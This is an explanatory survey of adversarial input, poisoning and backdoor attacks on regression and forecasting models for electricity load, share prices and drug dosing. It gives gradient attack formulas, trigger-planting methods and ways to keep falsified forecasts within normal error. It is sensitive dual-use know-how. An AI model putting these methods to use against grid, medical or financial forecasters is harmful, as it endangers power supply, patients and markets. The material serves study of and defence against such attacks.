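# Adversarial and backdoor attacks on regression and time-series forecasting models in finance, energy and healthcare

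## Regression, forecasting and the three ways to attack them

A regression model outputs a number on a continuous scale, such as a price, a drug dose or tomorrow's electricity demand. A classifier instead picks from a fixed list of labels, such as fraud or not fraud. A forecasting model is a regression model that predicts future values of one or more series from their past values. An attacker can cause errors in these models in three ways: changing the data that a trained model reads, tampering with the data it learns from, or planting a hidden rule that does nothing until a certain pattern appears. Most research on such attacks has dealt with classifiers, although many decisions in energy, finance and medicine depend on numerical predictions.

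A day-ahead load forecast predicts electricity demand, which grid operators call "load", for each hour of the next day. The *Day-Ahead System Summary* (2026) from CAISO, which operates most of California's grid, gives 24 hourly forecasts for 6 June 2026. They range from 17,887 megawatts in the thirteenth hour to 27,790 in the twenty-first. Operating reserves bring that evening peak to 29,505 megawatts. Actual demand becomes known only hour by hour on the day itself, when it is too late to start a slow power plant.

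An electricity demand forecast that is too high can keep unnecessary plants on standby, and one that is too low can leave the grid short of reserve in an emergency, according to PJM's explainer *Load Forecasting*. PJM runs the grid for more than 67 million people in 13 US states and the District of Columbia, and it aims to keep its forecasts for the week ahead within 3 percent of actual demand.

### Windows, horizons and channels

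To train a forecasting model, an engineer cuts one long record into many short training examples. Each example has an input window, the past values the model reads, and a horizon, the future values it has to predict. For instance, an eight-hour record with a four-hour window and a two-hour horizon gives three examples, each starting an hour after the previous one. In the first, the model reads hours 1 to 4 and predicts hours 5 and 6. In the second, it reads hours 2 to 5 and predicts hours 6 and 7. In the last, it reads hours 3 to 6 and predicts hours 7 and 8.

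A record of T values yields N = T − L − H + 1 forecasting samples, each pairing a window of L values with the next H values, the forecast horizon (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026, *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*). For example, a year of hourly load has 8,760 values, so a one-week window (168 hours) and a one-day horizon (24 hours) yield 8,569 samples.

The overlap has consequences for an attacker. In the eight-hour example, hour 4 appears in all three windows, while hour 6 is part of the answer twice and part of the question once. In the year-long record a typical hour turns up in 168 windows and 24 horizons, so one falsified meter reading touches 192 exercises. But the overlap also ties the attacker's hands. The record holds a single value for each hour, and whoever falsifies it cannot show one version to this hour's forecast and a different version to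 the next. Su and colleagues object that earlier attack methods ignored this and worked out a separate change for every window. (An attacker who intercepted each query on its way to the model could still do that. One who edits the stored record could not.)

Many data sets contain several parallel series, called channels. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) uses nearly four years of readings from one household, in seven channels: active power, reactive power, voltage, current and three sub-meters. Its models take all seven as input and predict only active power. Other models predict every channel at once. The Electricity data set, a standard benchmark described in *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024), has 321 channels of hourly consumption. A one-week window contains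 53,928 numbers, and an attacker may need access to only some of them.

All three industries use the same kinds of forecasting models. In energy they predict load and wind farm output, in finance they predict prices, and in healthcare they predict vital signs or a patient's blood glucose half an hour ahead. Some regression models in finance and medicine don't use a time-series window. A model that sets a loan's interest rate uses an application form, and one that suggests a drug dose uses a patient's record. The models range from linear formulas and decision trees to neural networks. The networks include recurrent ones, which process a series step by step, convolutional ones, which slide a small filter along it, and transformers, which weigh all parts of the window against one another. Pretrained forecasters, or time-series foundation models, are a newer kind. They are trained on many series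 from many fields and can predict new ones with little or no further training.

### Measuring how wrong a forecast is

The table below takes four evening hours from the California forecast and sets invented actual values beside them.

| Hour | Forecast (MW) | Actual, invented (MW) | Error (MW) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 24,906 | 25,006 | +100 | 10,000 |
| 19 | 26,801 | 26,601 | −200 | 40,000 |
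| 20 | 27,544 | 27,844 | +300 | 90,000 |
| 21 | 27,790 | 28,390 | +600 | 360,000 |

Mean absolute error (MAE) averages the misses without their signs, which gives (100 + 200 + 300 + 600) / 4 = 300 megawatts. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared misses in the last column, which gives 500,000 / 4 = 125,000 squared megawatts. Because that unit is hard to picture, people often take the square root to get the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is about 354 megawatts here.

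RMSE squares each error, so large misses count for more. If the forecast had been off by exactly 300 megawatts in every hour, both MAE and RMSE would be 300. If it had been perfect for three hours and off by 1,200 in the last, MAE would still be 300 but RMSE would be 600. An attack that spoils one critical hour will therefore show up more clearly in RMSE than in MAE. None of the three measures keeps the sign, so a forecast that is always 300 too low scores the same as one that is always 300 too high, although only the first leaves the grid short. The worst miss in the table, 600 megawatts, is about 2 percent of demand, which is within PJM's target range, so a deliberate error of that size could pass for an ordinary forecasting error.

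Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize its average error over all the training examples, very often the mean squared error (MSE).

### Where each attack enters

PJM (2023) described how it produces and uses its short-term load forecasts. PJM takes a weighted average of weather forecasts from three vendors and combines it with past load, past weather, and flags for the day of the week and holidays. A suite of neural networks and algorithms that search for similar past days use these inputs to produce an hourly forecast for the next seven days, which is updated every hour. PJM routinely retrains the networks, and dispatchers correct the forecast by hand throughout their shift. The forecast helps PJM choose which plants should run the next day and decide whether a plant or line can go out of service for repairs. The day-ahead market uses the demand that buyers bid rather than this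 forecast, but PJM's members often consult the forecast when they plan those bids.

An input attack occurs near the end of this route, just before the prediction. It is a small, deliberate change to the data a trained model reads, made to shift its output without altering the model itself. The change might be to a meter reading or a vendor's temperature forecast. Temperature matters because, by PJM's figures, one degree Fahrenheit changes demand by roughly 2,600 megawatts on hot days. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference vocabulary of the US standards agency NIST, calls this an "evasion attack" and the altered input an "adversarial example".

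In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes or adds to the stored history before training, so that the model later makes errors on unaltered inputs. The attacker may want the model to perform badly overall or to fail only in a few chosen cases. Poisoning and input attacks overlap when an operator retrains routinely, because a falsified reading is an input today and training data at the next retraining.

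A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned in training, that leaves the model's behaviour normal until a trigger appears in its input. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the finished model reads. An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the training code, particularly when the model's owner has outsourced the training.

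A forecaster has no labels to falsify, as a backdoored classifier does, so *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a target pattern, which is the future series that the backdoored model should output when it sees the trigger. The attacker picks some moments in the training record, adds the trigger to the few values just before each one, and overwrites the values just after it with the target pattern. When the engineer cuts the record into training examples, some have the trigger in the window and the pattern in the horizon. The model learns that the pattern follows the trigger, just as it learns that demand rises towards evening. Some windows will contain only part of the trigger, and Lin and colleagues assume that these do not activate the backdoor.

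Judging a backdoor requires two numbers. The clean error is the distance between prediction and truth on untouched inputs, and a low value means the model still appears normal. The attack error is the distance between prediction and target pattern on inputs that contain the trigger, and a low value usually means the attack works. It can also be low by chance, if the target pattern resembles what the model would have predicted anyway. When Lin and colleagues looked for the moments most vulnerable to attack, they therefore also measured how close the predictions of a model without the backdoor came to the target pattern.

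### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its structure and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Many cases fall between the two. Researchers often assume white-box access simply to find out how bad the worst case is, but it is realistic when the attacker is an insider or the model is public, according to *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), a paper on energy forecasting. Pretrained forecasters make the second situation more likely. Users typically run them with their parameters frozen, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, so anyone who downloads the same published model has an exact copy of the target. Even when a model is private, data related to it may be public. US federal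 grid data, for example, include both demand and day-ahead demand forecasts, according to Catalyst Cooperative's guide *EIA Form 930*.

As for aims, an untargeted attack tries to make the forecast worse in any way at all, and a targeted attack tries to bring it close to values that the attacker has chosen. Zhang and colleagues cover both with one formula:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \sigma \cdot \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

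Here x is the input window, δ the change to it, f the model, and 𝓛 an error measure such as the MSE. The attacker pushes the forecast away from a reference series y when σ = +1 and pulls it towards y when σ = −1.

For untargeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues use the model's own undisturbed forecast as the reference, because the attacker knows tomorrow's demand no better than the grid operator does. They also build their targets from this forecast, multiplying it by a factor a and adding an offset c that may vary over the horizon. Setting a to 0.95 would lower the June peak from 27,790 megawatts to about 26,400. An offset that grows by 50 megawatts an hour would leave the forecast right at the start of the day and 1,200 megawatts too high by the end. A negative a turns the curve upside down, and an offset applied only in selected hours could change just the evening peak. *INTARG* (2026), a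 paper on real-time attacks, also mentions the looser aims of systematic bias and over- or under-estimation, where the attacker cares about the direction and not about exact values.

A successful attack is harder to define for a regression model than for a classifier. Mode and Hoque's formal definition counts an altered input as adversarial if the new prediction differs from the old one. This is a meaningful test when the prediction is a label, but nearly any change to the input of a regression model moves the output slightly, perhaps by a fraction of a megawatt. The more useful measure is how far the forecast moves for a given size of input change.

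Every attack of this kind limits the size of δ, which researchers usually measure in one of two ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean norm, or L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker raises every reading in a 168-hour window by 100 megawatts, the L-infinity norm is 100 and the Euclidean norm is 100 × √168, or about 1,296. If the attacker instead raises only one reading, by 1,296 megawatts, the Euclidean norm is about the same, but the L-infinity norm is about thirteen times as large. A Euclidean limit can therefore allow a single spike that an engineer would spot on a chart, while an L-infinity limit allows a slight shift of the whole week.

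Su and colleagues call L-infinity the most common norm, and Lin and colleagues apply it to both the trigger and the target pattern. *Fre-CW* (2025), a paper on targeted attacks, uses the Euclidean norm. Zhang and colleagues found a single norm too crude for time series, so they cap both the largest change and the share of time steps the attacker may alter. They scale the cap on the largest change to the series' natural variation, because a change of 100 megawatts is tiny for California but large for a small town.

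## Why most research has been about classifiers

Papers on attacks against regression models tend to open by saying that hardly anyone has studied the subject. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, called it "critical yet understudied". Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025), in *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*, found "practically no publications", although the literature review that follows describes several. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) makes a similar point, as do Zhang and Frank (2026) about provable defences in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*.

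These remarks are weak evidence, since authors have a reason to present their topic as neglected. They can also be wrong. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, could find only one earlier paper on poisoning regression models. But Alfeld, Zhu and Barford had published a poisoning attack on autoregressive models, which forecast a series from its own past values, in 2016. Großhans and colleagues had a paper on adversarial regression at a leading machine learning conference in 2013. (Both appear in the reference list of *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (2025).)

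The only real count of attacks by target comes from *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025). Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues searched four databases for new input attacks on models that read tables of data, such as loan applications. They kept 53 papers describing 61 attacks, of which 58 (95 percent) target classifiers. Their search required the phrase "tabular data", so it probably missed most work on time series.

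There seems to be no count for forecasting. The closest is *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), which covers 127 papers from 2019 to 2025. It puts 42 of them under time series classification and human activity recognition, 23 under reinforcement learning, and 14 under medical and financial series. It has no category for forecasting, although "forecasting" was one of the search terms. This is partly because the survey was meant to cover classification and reinforcement learning.

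### Why classifiers came first

Nobody seems to have tested the proposed reasons for the imbalance. Researchers offer them in a sentence or two, usually hedged with "may" or "most likely", and some fit the evidence much better than others.

One of the better explanations is historical. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network name the wrong object, and much of the work that followed also used image classifiers. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019) covers 66 attack papers, of which 28 deal with image classification, 9 with text, 8 with malware and 6 with speech. According to Su and colleagues, researchers who turned to forecasting at first treated a series as a one-dimensional image. These researchers kept the attack and replaced the classifier's error measure with the mean squared error.

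That swap was easy, which suggests that technical difficulty had little to do with the delay. Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, converted the Carlini-Wagner attack, a well-known method for attacking classifiers. The original searches for a small change to the input that lifts the score of the wanted class above all the others, while the converted version searches for one that raises the output by at least a chosen amount. A few months later, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, still left out the Carlini-Wagner attack and another well-known method, DeepFool, on the grounds that both rely on features of classifiers such as the decision boundary, the border between inputs that get one label and inputs that get another.

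Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that regression models may also face fewer attackers. Their figures give this some support. Of their 53 papers, 19 concern cybersecurity and only 5 concern finance. In cybersecurity, attackers are common and the main questions have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a message is spam or a program is malware. Spammers were trying to get past filters long before anyone attacked a neural network, so a researcher who wanted to study a realistic attacker would naturally have chosen a classifier.

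The success of an attack is also easier to measure on a classifier. The attack success rate is the share of altered inputs that get a wrong label. Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, point out that regression has no "natural margins", which makes it hard to define an attack or its success. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, consider this the most likely reason that most research has been about classifiers.

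*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) shows the difference on a single task, predicting a car's steering angle from a camera image. In the classification version, the model chose between left, straight and right, and the attack succeeded 100 percent of the time when it was allowed to alter the image enough. In the regression version, the model output the angle itself. The attack raised the maximum squared error from 0.002 to 0.014, and in one example it moved the steering angle from −4.25 degrees to −2.25. That change probably would not count as a successful attack on a straight, empty road. The classification result is easier to publicize because readers can understand it without details such as the width of the road.

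The same problem held back provable defences. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives a guarantee for classifiers. The defender adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common answer, and the proof gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter that answer. Nguyen and Raff had seen no obvious way to extend proofs of this sort to regression, because the proofs require the output to stay the same. A regression output should change with its input, as when a load model predicts different demand on a hotter day.

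Newer guarantees get around this with a tolerance, ε. Zhang and Frank average a model's output over noisy copies of the input and prove that no attack within a radius R can move this average by more than ε. In the simplest version,

$$R = \sigma\sqrt{\log\left(1 + \frac{\epsilon^2}{C}\right)}$$

where σ is the size of the noise and C is the variance of the model's outputs under that noise. Suppose σ is 100 megawatts and the outputs vary with a standard deviation of 200 megawatts, so that C is 40,000. A tolerance of 300 megawatts gives a radius of about 109 megawatts, measured by the Euclidean norm, and a tolerance of 600 gives about 152. (Spread evenly over a 168-hour window, 109 megawatts is only about 8 per reading.) The mathematics works for any ε, but somebody has to choose it. *TrajRS* (2026), which deals with predicting the paths of pedestrians, goes back to a yes-or-no question: does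 the predicted path lie within a chosen safety threshold of the true one?

Regression's lack of a decision boundary helps explain why guarantees for it came late. It is a less convincing explanation for why attack papers favoured classifiers, because the attacks were easy to adapt to regression.

A shortage of data is the weakest explanation. Dyrmishi and colleagues mention the limited availability of regression datasets, but Nguyen and Raff used public data on house prices, murders, CT scans and ship engines, and Müller and colleagues tested their attack on 26 datasets. Gupta and colleagues combined three public datasets with an industrial one on flight arrival times, which had more than two million training examples. Outsiders probably do lack records of the decisions that followed each prediction, such as which power plant the operator would have started or what the doctor would have done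 about an odd-looking dose. Without these records, they can measure how far an attack moved a prediction but have to guess how much the change mattered.

### Measuring success without a label

The simplest substitute for the attack success rate is growth in error. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an attack raised an undefended model's RMSE on a wine dataset from 0.75 to over 15, while the best defended model's RMSE rose from 0.79 to 0.96. A difference that large is clear without a threshold. Smaller effects are harder to judge because their apparent size depends on the metric. Legashev and colleagues report that their attack on a model of wireless signal loss increased the MSE by 33 percent, from 38.51 to 51.40. The same change is a rise of about 16 percent in RMSE, which makes the attack seem half as strong.

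Judging an attack by the growth in error also requires a baseline, so Gupta and colleagues compared their attack with random noise of the same size. On the flight data, the attack raised the mean absolute error from 0.0092 to 0.0209, while random noise raised it only to about 0.0096. They also measured the fooling error, the distance between the predictions before and after the attack, which can be calculated without knowing the true values. In a test on red wine, random noise moved the predictions by 0.04 to 0.05 on average but left their accuracy almost unchanged, presumably because it moved about as many predictions towards the true values as away from them.

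If the attacker wants the model to output a particular value, the natural measure is the distance between the output and that value, as with a backdoor's attack error. Arce and colleagues plot results like this against the size of the change the attacker is allowed to make, which gives a curve instead of a single success rate. Their models assign probabilities to a range of outcomes, so they also consider an attacker who wants to change how certain the model appears. Such an attack could make a forecast falsely confident without moving its central value, and a measure based only on the central value would miss it.

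A third option is to choose a tolerance and count the predictions that fall outside it. This makes it possible to report a success rate again, but the rate depends on the tolerance. Deng and colleagues put steering angles on a scale from −1 to 1 and counted an attack as successful if it moved the angle by more than 0.3. Four of their five attacks averaged a 98 percent success rate when the attacker knew the model, but success rates fell at higher thresholds. Meng and colleagues, who attacked models that estimate drowsiness and reaction time from brain waves, required a shift of 0.2 and reached nearly 100 percent. The two studies' success rates can't be meaningfully compared because they use different tolerances for different quantities.

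A tolerance is most useful when it comes from the application. Müller and colleagues studied models that suggest doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and counted a dose as acceptable if it was within 20 percent of the correct one. After they added 2 percent of poisoned data, the median error across their models rose by 29 percent and the number of acceptable doses fell by 21 percent. Models with larger increases in error did not always lose more acceptable doses. The neural network's error grew by 23 percent and it lost 11 percent of its acceptable doses, while a support vector model's error grew by 15 percent and it lost 14 percent.

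Energy companies and hospitals ultimately care about the consequences of the decisions they base on a forecast. The example below uses two hours from the California forecast of 6 June 2026 and assumes that demand exactly matches the original forecast, but that an attacker has lowered that forecast by 5 percent. The spare capacity and prices are invented, and the example ignores operators' emergency reserves.

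| | Hour 13 | Hour 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual demand (MW) | 17,887 | 27,790 |
| Falsified forecast (MW) | 16,993 | 26,400 |
| Missing power (MW) | 894 | 1,390 |
| Spare capacity of running plants (MW) | 2,000 | 800 |
| Emergency purchase (MW) | 0 | 590 |
| Extra cost | $0 | $554,600 |

In hour 13, the plants already running produce more, at the price the operator would have paid anyway. In hour 21, they run out of capacity, and the operator has to buy 590 megawatts for an hour at $1,000 per megawatt-hour instead of the usual $60. The percentage error is the same in both hours, and squaring the errors makes the evening miss count only about 2.4 times as much as the afternoon one, far less than the difference in cost.

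In driving research, too, a numerical measure can fail to show whether an attack succeeded. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) tried measuring attack strength by summing the steering angles over a drive. In two of three scenarios, the sum was very similar for a normal drive, a failed attack and a successful attack. If a car swerves one way and then the other, the angles can cancel out even though the car has left its path. Summing the absolute differences from the normal drive's angles reduced the problem.

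### What changes when the target is a forecast

Lin and colleagues compare backdoor attacks on forecasting models with earlier ones on classifiers. The table below puts their comparison into plain words.

| | Image or text classification | Time series classification | Multivariate forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | A label | A label | A sequence of values |
| Must the attacker act before the next values are known? | No | No | Yes |
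| Must the target itself look normal? | No | No | Yes |
| Can an example contain only part of the attack? | No | No | Yes |
| Are the data hard for people to check by eye? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do links between channels matter? | No | If there are several channels | Yes |

The first four rows come from forecasting, while the last two come from the data and would also apply to a heart-rhythm classifier.

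A classifier with ten labels has only nine wrong answers for each input, so a defender can check them one at a time, whereas a forecast can be wrong in infinitely many ways. Even an attacker who can only raise, lower or leave unchanged each hourly value in a one-day forecast has 3²⁴ patterns to choose from, or about 282 billion. A defence that tries every possible target is therefore impractical for forecasting models.

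Someone attacking a forecast also doesn't know the correct answer, unlike someone who alters a photo of a stop sign. When Lin and colleagues add a trigger to a live series, they have to fix its shape before the values it will alter arrive, because otherwise the forecasting system would already have received the real values. Researchers who test attacks on past data know what happened next, and an attack that uses this knowledge will look stronger than it could be in practice.

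Overlapping windows make it harder to separate clean data from poisoned data, because some training examples contain only part of a trigger or target pattern. Lin and colleagues therefore grade each example by how much of the pattern it contains. A defender who wants to remove the poisoned examples must also decide how much of the pattern an example can contain before it counts as poisoned.

Finally, people can agree that an altered photo still shows a stop sign, but few could make the same kind of judgement about 168 hourly readings from 321 electricity customers. Lin and colleagues therefore consider human judgement unreliable and use anomaly detectors, programs that look for unusual values, to test whether a trigger is well hidden. In tables of data, even a small change can be obvious. In an example from Dyrmishi and colleagues, "employed" becomes "unemployed" on a loan application. Only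 one entry has changed, but the form now describes a different applicant, whom a lender would be right to treat differently. Other changes break simple arithmetic, as when the total debt on a form no longer equals the mortgage plus the credit card debt. An automatic check can catch such errors without any knowledge of the model.

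## Changing the inputs at prediction time

Suppose a linear model predicts the next value of a series from the last three. It multiplies the latest value by 1.4, the one before by −0.6 and the oldest by 0.2, then adds the results. If those values are 95, 98 and 100, from oldest to latest, the forecast is 1.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 98 + 0.2 × 95 = 100.2.

An attacker who can change each value by at most 1 can increase the forecast the most by raising the values with positive weights and lowering the one with a negative weight. The series becomes 96, 97, 101 and the forecast becomes 102.4. The forecast has increased by 2.2, although no input changed by more than 1.

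The same reasoning gives a limit for every linear model. If w holds the weights, δ the changes and ε the largest change allowed to any one input, then

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\delta_i\Big| \;\le\; \sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

So the forecast can move by at most the size limit times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 1 × (1.4 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 2.2. The attack above moves it by this maximum, so no other changes within the size limit can move it further.

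Raising all three inputs by 1 would have moved the forecast by only 1.0, because the weights add up to 1. The attack moved the forecast further by changing the shape of the series. It increased the last rise from 2 to 4, and the model extrapolates from that rise. A plain average of the three values would never move by more than 1.0 if no input changed by more than 1, but it would lag behind a rising series.

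Longer input windows let an attacker move the forecast further. If a model reads 168 hourly values and gives each a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, an attacker can move the forecast by up to 8.4 times the limit on the change to each value. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the forecast by about 0.65 times the limit. This probably explains why random noise did so little harm in the tests by Gupta and colleagues.

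*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) also gives the best attack for other size limits. If the Euclidean norm of the changes is limited to 1, the best attack makes each change proportional to the weight on that value, which moves the three-value forecast by 1.54. If the sum of the absolute changes is limited to 1, the best attack puts the whole change on the latest value, which moves the forecast by 1.4.

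### From linear models to neural networks

For very small changes to its inputs, a neural network behaves almost like a linear model whose weights depend on the inputs' starting values. These weights make up the gradient, which gives the amount the output rises or falls per unit change in each input. Training software already computes gradients with respect to the model's parameters, and an attacker with white-box access can use it to compute gradients with respect to the inputs.

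The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues invented for image classifiers, takes one step:

$$\delta = \epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big)$$

Every input moves by the full limit ε, up or down, in whichever direction increases the error measure 𝓛. With the squared error as 𝓛, the gradient for a single predicted number is

$$\nabla_x\,(f(x)-y)^2 = 2\,(f(x)-y)\,\nabla_x f(x)$$

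The first factor shows whether the forecast is already too high or too low, and the attack pushes it further in that direction. If the true value in the example is 99, the forecast of 100.2 is too high, so the attack raises it to 102.4 and the squared error grows from 1.44 to 11.56. If the true value is 103, the attack lowers the forecast to 98.0. When the model predicts 24 hours at once, the gradient is the sum of 24 such terms, and the hours with the largest errors get the most weight.

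One large step relies on slopes that may hold only nearby. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, as Su and colleagues set out for forecasting:

$$\delta^{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta^{k} + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\,\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta^{k}), y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and clipping cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually means the same procedure with a random starting point inside the limit. "Projection" means moving a change that is too large back to the nearest allowed one, which for an L-infinity limit is the same as clipping.

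Repeating an attack over many small steps does not always make it much stronger. Nguyen and Raff attacked small networks with one hidden layer, allowing changes of 0.1 to normalized inputs. On Boston house prices, FGSM raised the mean squared error from 14.7 to 48.3, and ten steps of PGD raised it to 48.9. With either attack, the typical error (RMSE) rose from about $3,800 to about $7,000. The extra steps added little, probably because the networks were close to linear over such short distances. Results varied far more between datasets than between attacks. PGD increased the error by about 9 percent on the murder data but nearly a hundredfold on one of the ship-engine measures, where the clean error was tiny.

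In 2020 Mode and Hoque found a larger benefit from iteration in an early test on multivariate forecasting. They trained a convolutional network (CNN) and two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU) on two tasks, predicting a household's hourly power use from 14 hours of readings and predicting Google's opening share price from 60 days of data. Both attacks could change each normalized input value by at most 0.2. BIM took 200 steps of 0.001, just enough to reach the limit if every step went in the same direction. The table shows how much the RMSE increased.

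| Model | Power, FGSM | Power, BIM | Stock, FGSM | Stock, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 19.9% | 25.9% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| LSTM | 12.3% | 22.9% | 12.9% | 27.2% |
| GRU | 11.0% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 28.9% |

When Mode and Hoque raised the limit, the damage from BIM kept growing while the damage from FGSM grew little, as expected if the slopes at the starting point no longer hold further away. Some individual forecasts changed much more than the average. In one hour, BIM cut the CNN's power forecast from 2.10 to 0.37 kilowatts, and in another raised it from 4.51 to 6.94. But Mode and Hoque picked these hours as illustrations, and an increase of about a quarter in RMSE is modest for such a high limit.

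### The missing true value

All these formulas contain y, the true future value, which a real attacker doesn't have. Papers that test attacks on old data don't always make clear that the attack uses y. Mode and Hoque, for example, use one symbol for both the model's prediction and the true value.

Balda and colleagues show that FGSM and BIM fail when the model's own prediction is substituted for the true value y, even though a good model's prediction should be close to it. The forecast then starts exactly at its reference value, so f(x) − y is zero, and so is the whole gradient. Both methods would leave the input unchanged, however many steps BIM took.

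One remedy is to start from a small random change, as PGD does. In the three-value example, starting with the latest value 0.1 higher puts the forecast 0.14 above its reference, and following the gradient then raises it to 102.4. If the latest value starts 0.1 lower, the forecast falls to 98.0 instead. The attack moves the forecast far in both cases, but the random start determines the direction.

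Another remedy is to use the slopes of the forecast itself instead of the error measure. For a forecast covering many hours, these slopes form a table called the Jacobian, with a row for each predicted hour and a column for each input. Balda and colleagues use it to look for the input change that moves the whole forecast furthest. An exact solution exists when the limit on the size of the change is Euclidean. With an L-infinity limit the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently, so they use a fast approximation.

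An even simpler attack pushes the forecast in a chosen direction, which doesn't require knowing the true value. But this can make the forecast more accurate. If the true value turns out to be 102, an attack that raises the forecast from 100.2 to 102.4 reduces the error from 1.8 to 0.4. Su and colleagues describe a method by Jiao and colleagues that tries to avoid this by training one classifier to choose which windows to attack and another to guess whether to push each forecast up or down.

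Most of this research also assumes that changing the inputs does not change the true answer. Nguyen and Raff admit in a footnote that this is "not absolutely true". The assumption is safe for a falsified meter reading, since the city uses the same amount of electricity whatever the record contains. It is much less safe when a trader alters a model's inputs by buying shares, because those purchases may also affect tomorrow's price.

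### Choosing the direction, size and timing of the error

The zero gradient isn't a problem for an attacker who wants a particular wrong forecast, because the target y′ differs from the forecast from the start. The attack uses gradient descent to move the forecast closer to y′, instead of moving it away from the true value.

The attacker can either fix the size of the change and get as close to the target as possible, or fix the effect and look for the smallest change that achieves it. Meng and colleagues fixed the effect in their brain-wave attack and measured the change by its Euclidean norm. By that measure, the smallest change that raises the three-value forecast by 2.2 is about +1.31 to the latest value, −0.56 to the middle one and +0.19 to the oldest. Its norm is 1.43, compared with 1.73 for the attack that moved every value by 1, but the change to the latest value exceeds the earlier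 limit of 1.

Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting*, define targets for three kinds of aim:

- **Direction:** the target is y + α|y|, where y is the model's own forecast and α is +1 or −1. For a positive forecast, this means aiming at double the value or at zero.
- **Size:** the target is the forecast cut off at a threshold, which would hide a coming peak.
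- **Timing:** either of these aims applies only during a chosen period.

They tested the attacks on LSTM models of Google's share price and one household's power use. Each model read five time steps and predicted the next value, so a timed attack was simply one that the attacker switched on for 50 forecasts in a row. (Like most attacks in this section, it worked out a separate change for each window.)

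With a small size limit, FGSM and the iterated attacks did about equally well at shifting the share price forecast up or down. The target was too far away to reach, so each attack moved the forecast as far as it could. FGSM failed when the aim was to cut off a peak, because it always uses the full size limit and overshoots. If an attacker wanted to lower the three-value forecast from 100.2 to 100.0, a single full step would take it to 98.0, whereas small steps could stop near 100.0.

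Govindarajulu and colleagues also used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to compare the model's errors with and without each attack. The statistic is 0 when the two sets of errors have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap. The table gives the results for a limit of 0.1.

| Aim | Stock, FGSM | Stock, PGD | Power, FGSM | Power, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push up | 0.676 | 0.676 | 1.000 | 0.704 |
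| Push down | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.992 | 0.572 |
| Cut off peaks | 0.271 | 0.113 | 0.436 | 0.120 |
| Cut off peaks for 50 steps | 0.117 | 0.044 | 0.084 | 0.036 |
| Untargeted | 0.959 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

They conclude that targeted attacks are harder to detect than untargeted ones. The table only partly supports this, because an attack that alters only the peaks, or only 50 forecasts, leaves most errors unchanged, so a low value partly shows that the attack did less. The test also compares the model's errors, which requires the true values, and a grid operator or trader gets those only after acting on the forecast. A defender who wants to stop an attack in time has to examine the inputs instead.

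An attacker can also time attacks to do the most harm. *INTARG* attacks when the model is confident and the expected error is largest, and it increased the prediction error up to 2.42-fold while attacking fewer than 10 percent of time steps.

### Matching a chosen series

A more ambitious attacker may want the whole forecast to follow a chosen curve. *Fre-CW* does this by adapting the Carlini-Wagner attack and adding a comparison of frequencies. The Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. In an electricity record, the daily cycle appears as a strong wave that repeats every 24 hours, and hour-to-hour jitter as weak, fast waves.

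The attack minimizes a weighted mix of two losses:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{freq}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{time}}$$

$$L_{\text{time}} = \|x'-x\|_2 + \text{MSE}(f(x'),\,y')$$

$$L_{\text{freq}} = |\mathcal{F}(x')-\mathcal{F}(x)| + |\mathcal{F}(f(x'))-\mathcal{F}(y')|$$

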